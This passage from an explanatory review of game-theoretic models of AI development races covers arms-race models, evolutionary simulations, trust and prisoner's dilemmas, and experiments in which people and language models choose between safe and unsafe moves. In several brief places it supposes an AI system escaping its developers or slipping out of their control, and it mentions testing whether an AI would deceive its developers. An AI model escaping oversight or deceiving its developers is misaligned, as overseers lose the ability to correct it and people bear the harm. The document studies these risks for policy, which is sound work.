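where $m$ is the "decisiveness" of the race. With $d = 0.1$, the state ahead wins 52% of the time if $m = 1$, 65% if $m = 6$ and nearly always if $m = 60$. As $m$ grows without limit, the model becomes the one from 2013.

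More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge. In the paper's main illustration, with $\mu = 1.44$ and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is riskier only when decisiveness, $m$, is above about 6. Below that, the benefit when rivals learn that they are far apart in capability, and so have less reason to compete, outweighs the danger when they learn that they are close.

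Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology extends an existing one, and low when it depends on finding an unknown idea. If larger versions of today's language models are enough for AGI, the race is probably decisive. If AGI still needs one or two big ideas, as Hassabis thinks it might, luck matters more and developers gain less by cutting corners on safety.

The paper illustrates this with the atomic bomb. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was possible. The United States went on to spend heavily on it, and tested the bomb although the physicist Edward Teller feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. (The project's calculations had shown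 this to be improbable.)

Another example is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, perhaps hoping that the Americans would give up. The Americans believed they were far behind and built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and the war explains much of the change between 1940 and 1942. The missile race was also partly a race to build more of an existing weapon, which the paper treats as a different kind of race.

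Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions, but its rival's carelessness may cancel part of the benefit. When neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is at its maximum, and both contribute equally to the danger, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner mattered, unless the cap at full safety changes the result. This version fits AI better if a system could escape from any developer that trains it, including one in second place.

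### Safe and unsafe play over many steps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population, typically of 100 players, instead of assuming that developers calculate an equilibrium. The players meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing better.

A race takes $W$ steps. A safe player incurs a cost $c$ at each step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe player avoids this cost and moves at speed $s > 1$. (Here $s$ and $c$ are speed and cost, not safety and capability.) Each step brings a small benefit $b$, which faster players get more of, and the first to finish wins a large prize $B$. A player who always takes the unsafe option has a probability $p_r$ of a disaster that wipes out its winnings, and a player who does so half the time has half that risk. At each step, others may also discover a player's unsafe behaviour, and the player then earns nothing from that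 step.

Han and colleagues first look at a short race, in which the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. Two safe players share the prize after $W$ steps, which is worth $B/2W$ a step to each. Two unsafe players finish $s$ times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability $1 - p_r$. Safety is better for the pair if

$$\frac{B}{2W} > (1-p_r)\frac{sB}{2W}, \quad \text{or} \quad p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

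That doesn't mean safe behaviour will spread, because an unsafe player takes the whole prize from a safe one. If a player is as likely to meet one type as the other, playing safe does better only when

$$\frac{B}{2W} > (1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{W} + \frac{sB}{2W}\right), \quad \text{or} \quad p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

For an unsafe player who moves 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%.

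| Chance of disaster | Better for the players together | What spreads by imitation | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe play | Unsafe play | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Safe play | Unsafe play | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe play | Safe play | None |

Adding players who start safe and then copy their opponent's last move doesn't shift these thresholds. With more than two racers, the middle zone expands and the bottom one disappears, because a single unsafe racer is enough to win the prize. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reviews Han's work on sanctions, which found that punishing all unsafe play can hold back useful innovation in some short races.

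But the claim that enforcing safety is harmful below a 33% risk of disaster depends on which gains and losses the model includes. Finishing 1.5 times as fast counts as 1.5 times the benefit, so a 30% risk of disaster looks acceptable ($0.7 \times 1.5 = 1.05$). The only loss in a disaster is the racers' winnings, even in the version where the disaster hits all of them. This is reasonable for a failed product, but not for a catastrophe that kills bystanders. If the model included bystanders' losses, the 33% threshold could fall close to zero. The 78% threshold would stay where it is, because it depends only on the racers' own gains and losses. Regulation would then be useful across most of the range of risks.

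In a long race, the benefits along the way matter more than the distant prize, and monitoring can make players too cautious. With the paper's values of $b = 4$ and $c = 1$, a 50% chance at each step that unsafe play is discovered, and a 10% risk of disaster, two safe players earn about 1 each per step, while two unsafe players would earn 1.35 each. Safe play spreads anyway, because unsafe players lose so much when they are caught. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators need to know roughly how long the race is before they decide what to encourage, but the length of the race to AGI is among the things people disagree about most.

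In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues varied who competes with whom. Putting the players on a grid, where each one races only against its neighbours, made almost no difference, but unsafe play became much less common in networks where a few players have many connections and most have few. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by focusing on a few well-connected participants.

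That may work for the AI industry as a whole, where thousands of companies build on products from a few suppliers. It is less encouraging for the frontier, where a handful of companies all compete with one another. They resemble the fully connected population of the original model, in which unsafe play remained a problem.

### How many companies, and with how much money

In newer economic models, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting the same total resources among more firms leads the firms to put a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and, once it arrives, is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

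They also find that the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative for a firm once the number of firms passes a critical level, but firms keep racing anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prize is worth 10, a catastrophe costs every firm 20, and whoever builds AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. Building AGI is then worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$ to the firm that does it. But if four rivals are going to build it anyway, a fifth firm that stays out still faces an expected loss of 8. If it joins and has a one in five chance of being the one to build AGI, its expected loss falls to 6.8, assuming that joining doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. The firm would rather nobody raced, but it does better by racing if the others do. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda uses this to explain why AI executives warn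 about the technology while investing billions in it.

More money or computing power for each firm always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety depends on the critical number. When there are fewer firms than this, the extra resources can make AGI safer because firms can put them into safety work as well as speed, but with more firms they make it less safe. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a market with few firms. Nobody has measured the critical number for the real industry, so it is hard to use this result to choose a policy.

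Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think that if one firm credibly promised to slow down, its rivals would slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, expects this to achieve less. In Gan's main example, three companies each choose a fixed share of their computing power for research. When one adopts the slower pace that would be best for all three, the others slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than it would if one rule bound them all.

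Gan distinguishes two reasons companies go too fast: each wants to beat the others to the prize, and each considers only its own losses from the danger it creates. In Gan's example, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1%.

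The racing figures come from a scenario by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project rather than from Gan's model, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the companies choose that pace. The contrast with the common rule does come from the model, but it depends on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger. If every company raises the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25% but continues to race, the risk falls only to 54%.

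Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common pace if they all published their research findings immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. This is consistent with the earlier result about information, because a company that learns its rival's score finds out how close the race is but doesn't get the methods it needs to catch up. Gan accepts that real publication is slower and less complete, and that foreign rivals would also benefit.

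### Whether safety costs speed

All these models assume that becoming safer slows a developer down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this slowdown an "alignment tax" and mentions the safety researchers who left OpenAI and other companies in 2024 because they thought commercial deadlines were taking priority. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a company that delays a model for more testing and may lose customers to a less cautious competitor.

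But some safety work pays for itself. Training on human feedback, which grew partly out of research on alignment, made chatbots much more useful. Businesses may also prefer a model they can trust with their data. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies the commercial incentives that companies in an AI supply chain may have for investing in safety.

It is easy to see what this does to the 2013 model. Suppose each unit of safety costs $k$ points of score instead of one. The runner-up must then cut its safety by $D/k$ to overtake, and the leader's choice becomes

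$$s^* = \min\left(1, \frac{D}{ke}\right).$$

With $D = 0.2$ and $e = 0.5$, halving the competitive disadvantage of taking precautions raises the winner's safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Doubling the lead would have the same effect. If precautions carried no disadvantage, competition would not reduce safety. The models are therefore most convincing about precautions that take time and that customers don't notice, such as testing whether an AI would deceive its developers.

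The 2013 model assumes that any team can rule out a disaster by going slowly enough, which is too optimistic. If Tegmark is right that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, no team has that option yet. If the best available precautions gave only a 50% chance of success, even a developer with no competitors would face a 50% risk of disaster.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a company facing competition may delay a product to learn from its rivals' experiments. Premature release becomes more likely as the companies' technology becomes more alike.

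### One finish line and one decision

The 2013 model has one prize, and a team that comes second gets no other chance. A commentary in Lawfare objects that AI competition has no finish line. If the contest is a series of smaller prizes, losing one matters less, as it would with lower enmity. The small benefits in the Han model partly capture this. But Han and colleagues acknowledge that AGI may require solutions from several races running at different speeds, and their model includes only one race.

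The models take the size of the prize as given, so they can't show whether a winner could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Someone who doubts that such an advantage is possible should choose a lower $e$, which makes the race safer in the models.

The teams in the 2013 model also choose their safety level only once, so they can't slow down after a warning or punish a rival for speeding up. If a model allows for change over time, a larger lead may no longer make the race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model in which states decide when to use a risky technology, a moderately hostile state that is behind holds back until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in the same model, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

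The Han model has many steps, and one type of player reacts to what its opponent did. Its players still behave much more simply than real companies, or than the participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), who made a new decision every round. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any moment, so each can make its restraint depend on the other's.

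## Prisoner's dilemma or problem of trust

The race models are about how careful the contestants will be once they are racing. Whether two states could agree not to race depends on how each ranks four outcomes: neither races, only it races, both race, or only its rival races. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, which it takes to be the claim behind the familiar argument that holding back only lets somebody worse build AGI first. The main alternative is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt or coordination game.

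### Three games and their policies

| Game | A state's ranking, best to worst | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Only it races, neither races, both race, only its rival races | Both race |
| Trust dilemma | Neither races, only it races, both race, only its rival races | Neither races, or both race |
| Chicken | Only it races, neither races, only its rival races, both race | One races and the other holds back |

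In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back is worth little, because each side gains by breaking it even if the other side keeps its own. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for example by imposing penalties larger than the gain from racing.

In a trust dilemma, neither side gains by breaking a promise that the other keeps. Each side will keep its promise if it is confident enough that the other will, and evidence of what the other is doing can provide that confidence. A threat to race backfires, because a state that believes the threat will race too.

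The same threat can succeed in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. If the AI race were a game of chicken, a state could make its rival drop out by convincing it that it would never stop, but the result would be dangerous if both states tried this.

Tegmark's ranking fits none of the three games. He ranks a joint race last, as in chicken, but he also thinks racing alone is worse than mutual restraint.

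### How the cost of a catastrophe changes the game

An example shows how the same two states can move between a prisoner's dilemma and a problem of trust. For each state, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0, and a mutual pause 0.5. If either state races, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that reduces each state's payoff by $C$. A state that races alone always wins, and two racers each win half the time.

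A state then gets $0.85 - 0.15C$ if it races alone, $0.425 - 0.15C$ if both race, and $-0.15C$ if it holds back while its rival races.

| Cost of catastrophe ($C$) | Neither races | Only you race | Both race | Only your rival races | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.275 | −0.15 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.125 | −0.30 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.025 | −0.45 | Trust dilemma |
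| 10 | 0.5 | −0.65 | −1.075 | −1.50 | Trust dilemma |

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a problem of trust at $C = 2.33$, where racing alone is worth exactly as much as a mutual pause. At that point, a catastrophe is 2.33 times as far below a safe loss as a safe win is above it. A state that considers defeat by its rival almost as bad as extinction has a $C$ close to zero, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma however much it fears extinction.

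If its rival races, a state is always 0.425 better off racing than pausing, even at $C = 10$. The rival's racing already exposes both states to the catastrophe, so a state that joins in gains a chance of winning without adding danger. A higher $C$ can make a mutual pause stable, but in this illustration it never rules out a mutual race.

It also affects how much trust a state needs. If $q$ is the probability that the rival will hold back, holding back is the better choice when

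$$q > \frac{0.425}{0.075 + 0.15C}.$$

At $C = 3$ a state has to be at least 81% confident in its rival, and at $C = 10$ only 27%.

The result changes if a second racer adds to the danger, as it would if the loser's AI could also escape. If each racer carries an independent 15% risk, the total risk when both race is about 28%. When $C$ is above 2.83, a state then does better by holding back even if its rival races, as in Tegmark's ranking.

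### "The Manhattan Trap"

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They accept the two assumptions behind the case for racing, namely that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. But they argue that these assumptions make racing so dangerous that both states should prefer not to race.

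Their first danger is preventive war, which could begin with an attack on data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to race without provoking this, and a problem with each:

- The rival hasn't realised what superintelligence could do. But then it isn't racing, and there is no need to race against it.
- The project stays secret. But it would need enormous amounts of electricity and equipment, which a rival could probably notice.
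- The rival expects to win and sees no need to attack. But then the race is so close that neither side has any time to spare for safety.

Spying creates a similar problem. The project gains little lead over a rival that can steal its work, and a rival that can't steal it has more reason to attack.

The second danger is loss of control. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if it escaped. Rivals could match or stop gradual progress, so the advantage would have to come from sudden progress, which is the hardest to control. The third danger is that whoever controls the AI could overthrow democracy at home, as warnings about AI-enabled coups describe.

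Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting game with payoffs of 10 to each state if neither races and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that checks on compliance could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

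That conclusion depends heavily on the gap between 10 and 2. Katzke and Futerman write that both states would prefer not to build superintelligence if there is a "non-negligible probability" of war, loss of control or political breakdown. But 15% is hardly negligible, and in the illustration a state still does better by racing at $C = 2$. A state's choice depends on how bad the disaster is compared with losing, as well as on how likely it is.

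Their argument gets stronger if the dangers accumulate. If each of the three had an independent 15% chance, a racer would have only a 61% chance of avoiding them all, and the illustration's threshold would fall from 2.33 to 0.3. (This treats all three as equally bad for both states, although a coup in Washington wouldn't necessarily hurt Beijing.)

They also explain why a government might knowingly risk extinction. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will build it and become dominant. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will choose the 10% risk. An agreement that reduced China's chance to 5% would reverse the choice, even if American leaders were no more altruistic than before.

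### RAND's conditions for a race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out what would have to be true for the United States and China to face a prisoner's dilemma, and what would have to be true for them to face a problem of trust. They don't say which of the two applies.

Two countries each choose between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to build AGI gets $A$ and the other gets $B$. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability $x < 1/2$. If either country accelerates, both lose $c$ because of the extra danger.

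When its rival stays at baseline, a country that accelerates raises its chance of coming first from $0.5$ to $1 - x$. It is in a prisoner's dilemma if this is worth more than the extra danger:

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c.$$

If $c$ is larger than the left-hand side, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. If the rival accelerates, a country incurs $c$ whatever it does, so it always does better by accelerating too.

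With $A = 10$, $B = 4$ and $x = 0.3$, accelerating is worth 1.2. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the danger is 1 and a trust dilemma if it is 2. They can also move from the first to the second without greater fear if accelerating becomes worth less. It would be worth only 0.4 if the loser got 8 instead of 4, or 0.3 if luck mattered more and $x$ rose to 0.45.

Abraham and colleagues also let the race last for many rounds. In each round there is a probability $p$ that nobody builds AGI, and the countries then earn something from the AI they already have. Let $g$ be how much more a country earns per round by staying careful than by accelerating alone. If each country sticks to one strategy until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

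$$\frac{1-p}{p}\Big[(0.5 - x)(A - B) - c\Big] < g.$$

With the original numbers and $c = 1$, the bracket is 0.2. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, careful development has to earn only 0.02 more per round to prevent a race. If the chance is 90%, it has to earn 1.8 more. The everyday profits of careful AI could therefore prevent a race while AGI is far off, but they do much less to prevent one once it is near.

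It isn't clear that careful AI earns more. Companies make money by releasing better models sooner, so $g$ may well be negative, and ordinary profits could then turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. If accelerating earns just 0.1 more per round and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, the danger $c$ has to exceed 2.1, instead of 1.2, for restraint to be stable.

Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI. In their model, it arises only if the careful country is more likely to come first or extra danger is good for everyone. But that result assumes that $c$ is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, a limitation they acknowledge. Suppose one accelerating country creates a danger of 1, two create a danger of 3, and accelerating is still worth 1.2. Each country would then like to race alone, but neither would want to join a rival and add a danger of 2.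 This game is chicken, and it could describe a race in which the main risk is a crisis between two heavily automated militaries.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, develops a series of games and adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. These risks could also create conditions for cooperation.

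### The "suicide region"

The December 2025 paper *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is much more pessimistic about whether fear of a catastrophe can restrain anyone.

In its model, a country pays $I$ to deploy an AGI that is worth $V$ if it is safe. The AGI is safe with probability $\pi$, and otherwise it costs each country $D$. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

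$$\text{Leader: } \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad \text{Follower: } -(1-\pi)D.$$

The expected loss from disaster is the same for the leader and the follower, so leading is better than following whenever $\pi V > I$, whatever the size of $D$. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if $\pi V > I + (1-\pi)D$. When $V$ lies between these two thresholds, countries deploy even though they expect a net loss. The paper calls this range the suicide region.

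If $\pi = 0.8$, $I = 10$ and $D = 200$, the region runs from $V = 12.5$ to $V = 62.5$. At $V = 40$, the leader expects to lose 18 and the follower expects to lose 40, so each tries to be the leader. Doubling $D$ raises the upper end of the region to 112.5 and leaves the lower end unchanged.

The pressure to deploy first increases if a country thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If it expects an 80% chance of safety from its own system and 70% from the rival's, deploying first avoids an extra 10% risk of losing 200, which adds 20 to the expected payoff. The paper calls this bonus a "saviour premium". It formalises the argument that careful developers must not hold back, since those who worry most about catastrophe and trust their rivals least have the strongest reason to go first.

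This reasoning depends on the follower's payoff, which assumes that the rival deploys. If both countries could wait, each would get 0 instead of −40, and at $V = 40$ neither would want to deploy. The suicide region describes the choice between "both race" and "only your rival races", two outcomes whose gap in the earlier table was 0.425 at every level of $C$. The paper makes the same distinction in its comparison with RAND's work, in which Abraham and colleagues model countries that choose before a race begins. In the suicide-region model, the race is already under way and the rival's acceleration is the default.

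The disagreement is largely about whether it is too late to stop the race. The suicide-region paper accepts that reliable monitoring could let a leader ignore the competition while its rival is years from deploying. Near the finish, monitoring could have the opposite effect, because a country that sees it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system first.

The paper's solutions change the payoffs. If a developer had to put up collateral that it would lose by deploying an uncertified AGI, the loss from deploying would no longer be the same for leader and follower. The collateral would have to be $2D$, twice the cost of global ruin, to make the developer wait as long as would be best for both countries. According to the paper, nobody could pay that much. A smaller deposit would still help. The alternative is to share the prize. In the example with $D = 200$, the winner would have to give the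 follower about 44% of it, which is a large concession.

### The four worlds

Roussel and colleagues allow for more outcomes because they let the two states differ in capability and let luck affect who wins. They define $\Delta$ as the leader's advantage in capability, $W$ as how much better winning is than losing safely, $C$ as the cost of losing control, and $\sigma$ as technological uncertainty. Each state either races or pauses. Pausing has a safety level of 1, while racing has a safety level of $s = 0.85$, so a state that races and wins faces a 15% risk of catastrophe.

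If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\Delta/\sigma})$. Racing against a paused rival works like an extra 0.15 of capability. From this, Roussel and colleagues derive the cost at which a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses:

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1 - e^{-B}\right)(1 - P) - 1, \qquad B = \frac{1-s}{\sigma},$$

where $P$ is the state's own chance of winning when both choose the same. For two equal states with $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, $B$ is 1.5 and the threshold is

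$$\frac{1}{0.15} \times 0.777 \times 0.5 - 1 \approx 1.59.$$

A second formula gives the cost at which a state would pause even if its rival raced (here, 8.86). Together, the two formulas produce four "worlds". In preemption, the only stable outcome is a mutual race. In trust, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable. In safe harmony, the only stable outcome is a mutual pause. In subversion, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and can probably win anyway, while the laggard races to overtake it.

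| Leader's advantage ($\Delta$) | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $C$ below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues say that preemption dominates when the states are nearly level, because the temptation to cut corners is greatest then. Their formulas support this for a small gap but not for an exact tie. When the leader's advantage is 0.1, the laggard can overtake by racing, which raises its chance of winning against a paused leader from 27% to 62%. The leader isn't far enough ahead to ignore this. Two equal states have more to gain from a mutual pause, because each already has an even chance. When the advantage is 0.2, racing alone doesn't close the gap, so a leader that fears catastrophe can pause and stay ahead.

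More uncertainty favours restraint. If $\sigma$ doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the value of $C$ above which two equal states can sustain a mutual pause falls from 1.59 to 0.76, and the value above which a pause is the only stable outcome falls from 8.86 to 2.16. Racing brings less of an advantage when luck matters more, as Emery-Xu and colleagues also found for less decisive races. A smaller prize also favours restraint. With $W = 0.7$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the two thresholds are 0.81 and 5.9.

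Without uncertainty, the threshold for a stable pause between equals becomes 2.33, as in the simple illustration, and safe harmony disappears. Safe harmony exists in the full model because a paused state can still win. At $\sigma = 0.1$, a paused state beats an equal racing rival 18% of the time, and its AI is then safe. Pausing alone therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, and the harm from catastrophe no longer cancels out as it does in the suicide region. Fear can stop a race already under way only if one side pausing alone makes the outcome safer.

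In the model, a state that pauses keeps its chance of building superintelligence, and if it succeeds, the result is perfectly safe. This kind of "pause" is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. If nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe at any speed, a mutual pause would be worth less than the model assumes, unless the states actually stopped development.

### Where the payoffs come from

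The 15% is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which the median forecast for human extinction is often around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad. The estimate in an older survey was a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. These figures are for AI in general, but the model requires an estimate of how much riskier a race is than a pause.

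In the model, a higher risk from racing makes a mutual pause stable at lower values of $C$, but it also keeps a mutual race stable at higher ones. For equal states with $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, raising the risk from 5% to 30% lowers the point at which a pause becomes stable from $C = 2.9$ to 0.6, and raises the point up to which a race stays stable from $C = 5$ to 21. The race stays stable because the model ties speed to risk, so a racer that takes twice the risk also gets twice the speed advantage. Real developers might take large risks for little extra speed, or small risks for a lot of it.

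Governments also act on what they believe the payoffs to be. In the simple illustration with $C = 5$, a state that puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% sees a trust dilemma, but one that puts it at 5% sees a prisoner's dilemma and races. The first state then has to race as well, although it would have kept an agreement. Persuading one government to be cautious is therefore not enough if the other remains confident.

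Governments could also misjudge their chances. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides could expect to win. If each state in the illustration believed it had an 80% chance of winning a mutual race, then at $C = 1$ each would value that race at 0.53 and a mutual pause at 0.5. Neither would then want an agreement to pause, even if it fully trusted the other to comply.

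In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what it can actually do. Contributors disagree about whether speed would make those beliefs more dangerous. Sarah Kreps fears a long period in which neither side knows how far the other has got, and thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes developers cut corners. Kreps's argument is weaker if competitors hide their progress, as the models suggest they have reason to.

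Roussel and colleagues think perceptions are moving towards restraint. In March 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. That November, 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park that raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. A later poll found that 64% of Americans want no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Together these show that more people are worried, but $C$ measures how bad a catastrophe is compared with losing the race, and fear of losing has grown too. Bessent's remark that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead points to a low $C$.

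States don't have a single set of interests either. Roussel and colleagues note that an American governing party also has to win the next election, which can make a short-term lead more attractive than the country's long-term interest would justify. The same problem applies to Katzke and Futerman's third danger. A country as a whole may dread a small group using superintelligence to take control of it, but the people who decide whether to race could belong to that group and might see the takeover as part of what they would win.

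## How people, language models and companies behave in a race

In the race models, players either work out the best strategy or copy whoever is doing well. There is much less evidence about what anyone does in an actual race. Most of it comes from one experiment with paid participants, a repeat of that experiment with language models, and the conduct of OpenAI and Anthropic during 2026.

### An experiment with people

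In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a version of the Han model for money. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs and told each one to act for a company competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe simultaneously, then saw each other's choice.

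A Safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately:

| Your move | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20% chance of ending, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied for the lead split the prize.

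Only the winner risked a setback at the end of the race, and a setback meant losing everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can each expect 61 units if the maximum risk is 10%, 27 if it is 60%, and 7 if it is 90%. At the two higher levels, both players do much better if they always choose Safe. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against a rival who never does takes the whole prize, and can expect 99 units even at the 90% level.

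Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses before collecting data. They expected players to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and they expected each player's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. Of the 471 people they recruited, 340 finished, and the main regressions cover 338. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels, and their appetite for risk did not predict how often they did so.

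The payoffs may help explain the first failure. Moving from 60% to 90% barely changes the temptation to play Unsafe once against a careful rival, because the expected reward falls only from 103 units to 99.

The 10% group was added after the first results differed from the model's predictions. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which is significantly more than the other groups in a simple comparison, but not once the analysis allows for age, sex, nationality and appetite for risk. The three groups also played on different dates and had different members, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

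### How much the exploratory findings can bear

Neither hypothesis held, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players responded to their rivals. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move would have about a 70% chance after an Unsafe one. Players who opened with an Unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to play Unsafe later.

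The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe play, has weaker support. Four of the main regressions include a player's position in the race. The effect is statistically significant at the 5% level in only one of them (p = 0.048), and it is slightly reversed in the two simplest. The significant result applies to players after a round in which both chose Safe. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates suggest that being ahead made another Unsafe move more likely.

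The rules of the game make this finding hard to interpret. Unsafe moves carry a player forward, so reckless players tend to be in the lead regardless of how leading affects their play. A player with no hope of winning earns 1.4 units more per round from Unsafe than from Safe, whatever the rival does. That player also runs no risk, because only winners have setbacks. Some of those who fell behind may therefore have been collecting the extra money rather than trying to catch up. A real developer in second place is not protected from the consequences if its own system escapes.

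Searching a dataset for patterns will turn up some by chance, so exploratory results are mainly a guide to what the next experiment should test. The response to a rival's move deserves more trust than the effect of position, because it is strong in all the main regressions and fits older experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which many people copy their opponent's last move. But in the form of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline, both effects narrowly miss significance at the 5% level (p = 0.057 for the rival's move and p = 0.064 for position). The researchers also warn that these are associations, since everything earlier in a race shaped both players' choices.

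The experiment can't show that competition makes people less careful, because no group in it developed the technology without competitors. It also can't show how people behave when one player's recklessness could ruin both, which is what makes the AI race unusual. A setback in the experiment cost the winner at most a few pounds and cost nobody else anything.

### Language models in the same race

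A month later, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reported how language models played the game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Three of Google's smaller Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the paper's co-authors, so it isn't an independent check on their earlier work.

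The models also differed in how they reacted to the level of risk. The table gives the share of Unsafe moves for people and for the five models with a published breakdown. The second row shows the theory's prediction for a population of players who copy success.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Theory | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
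| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
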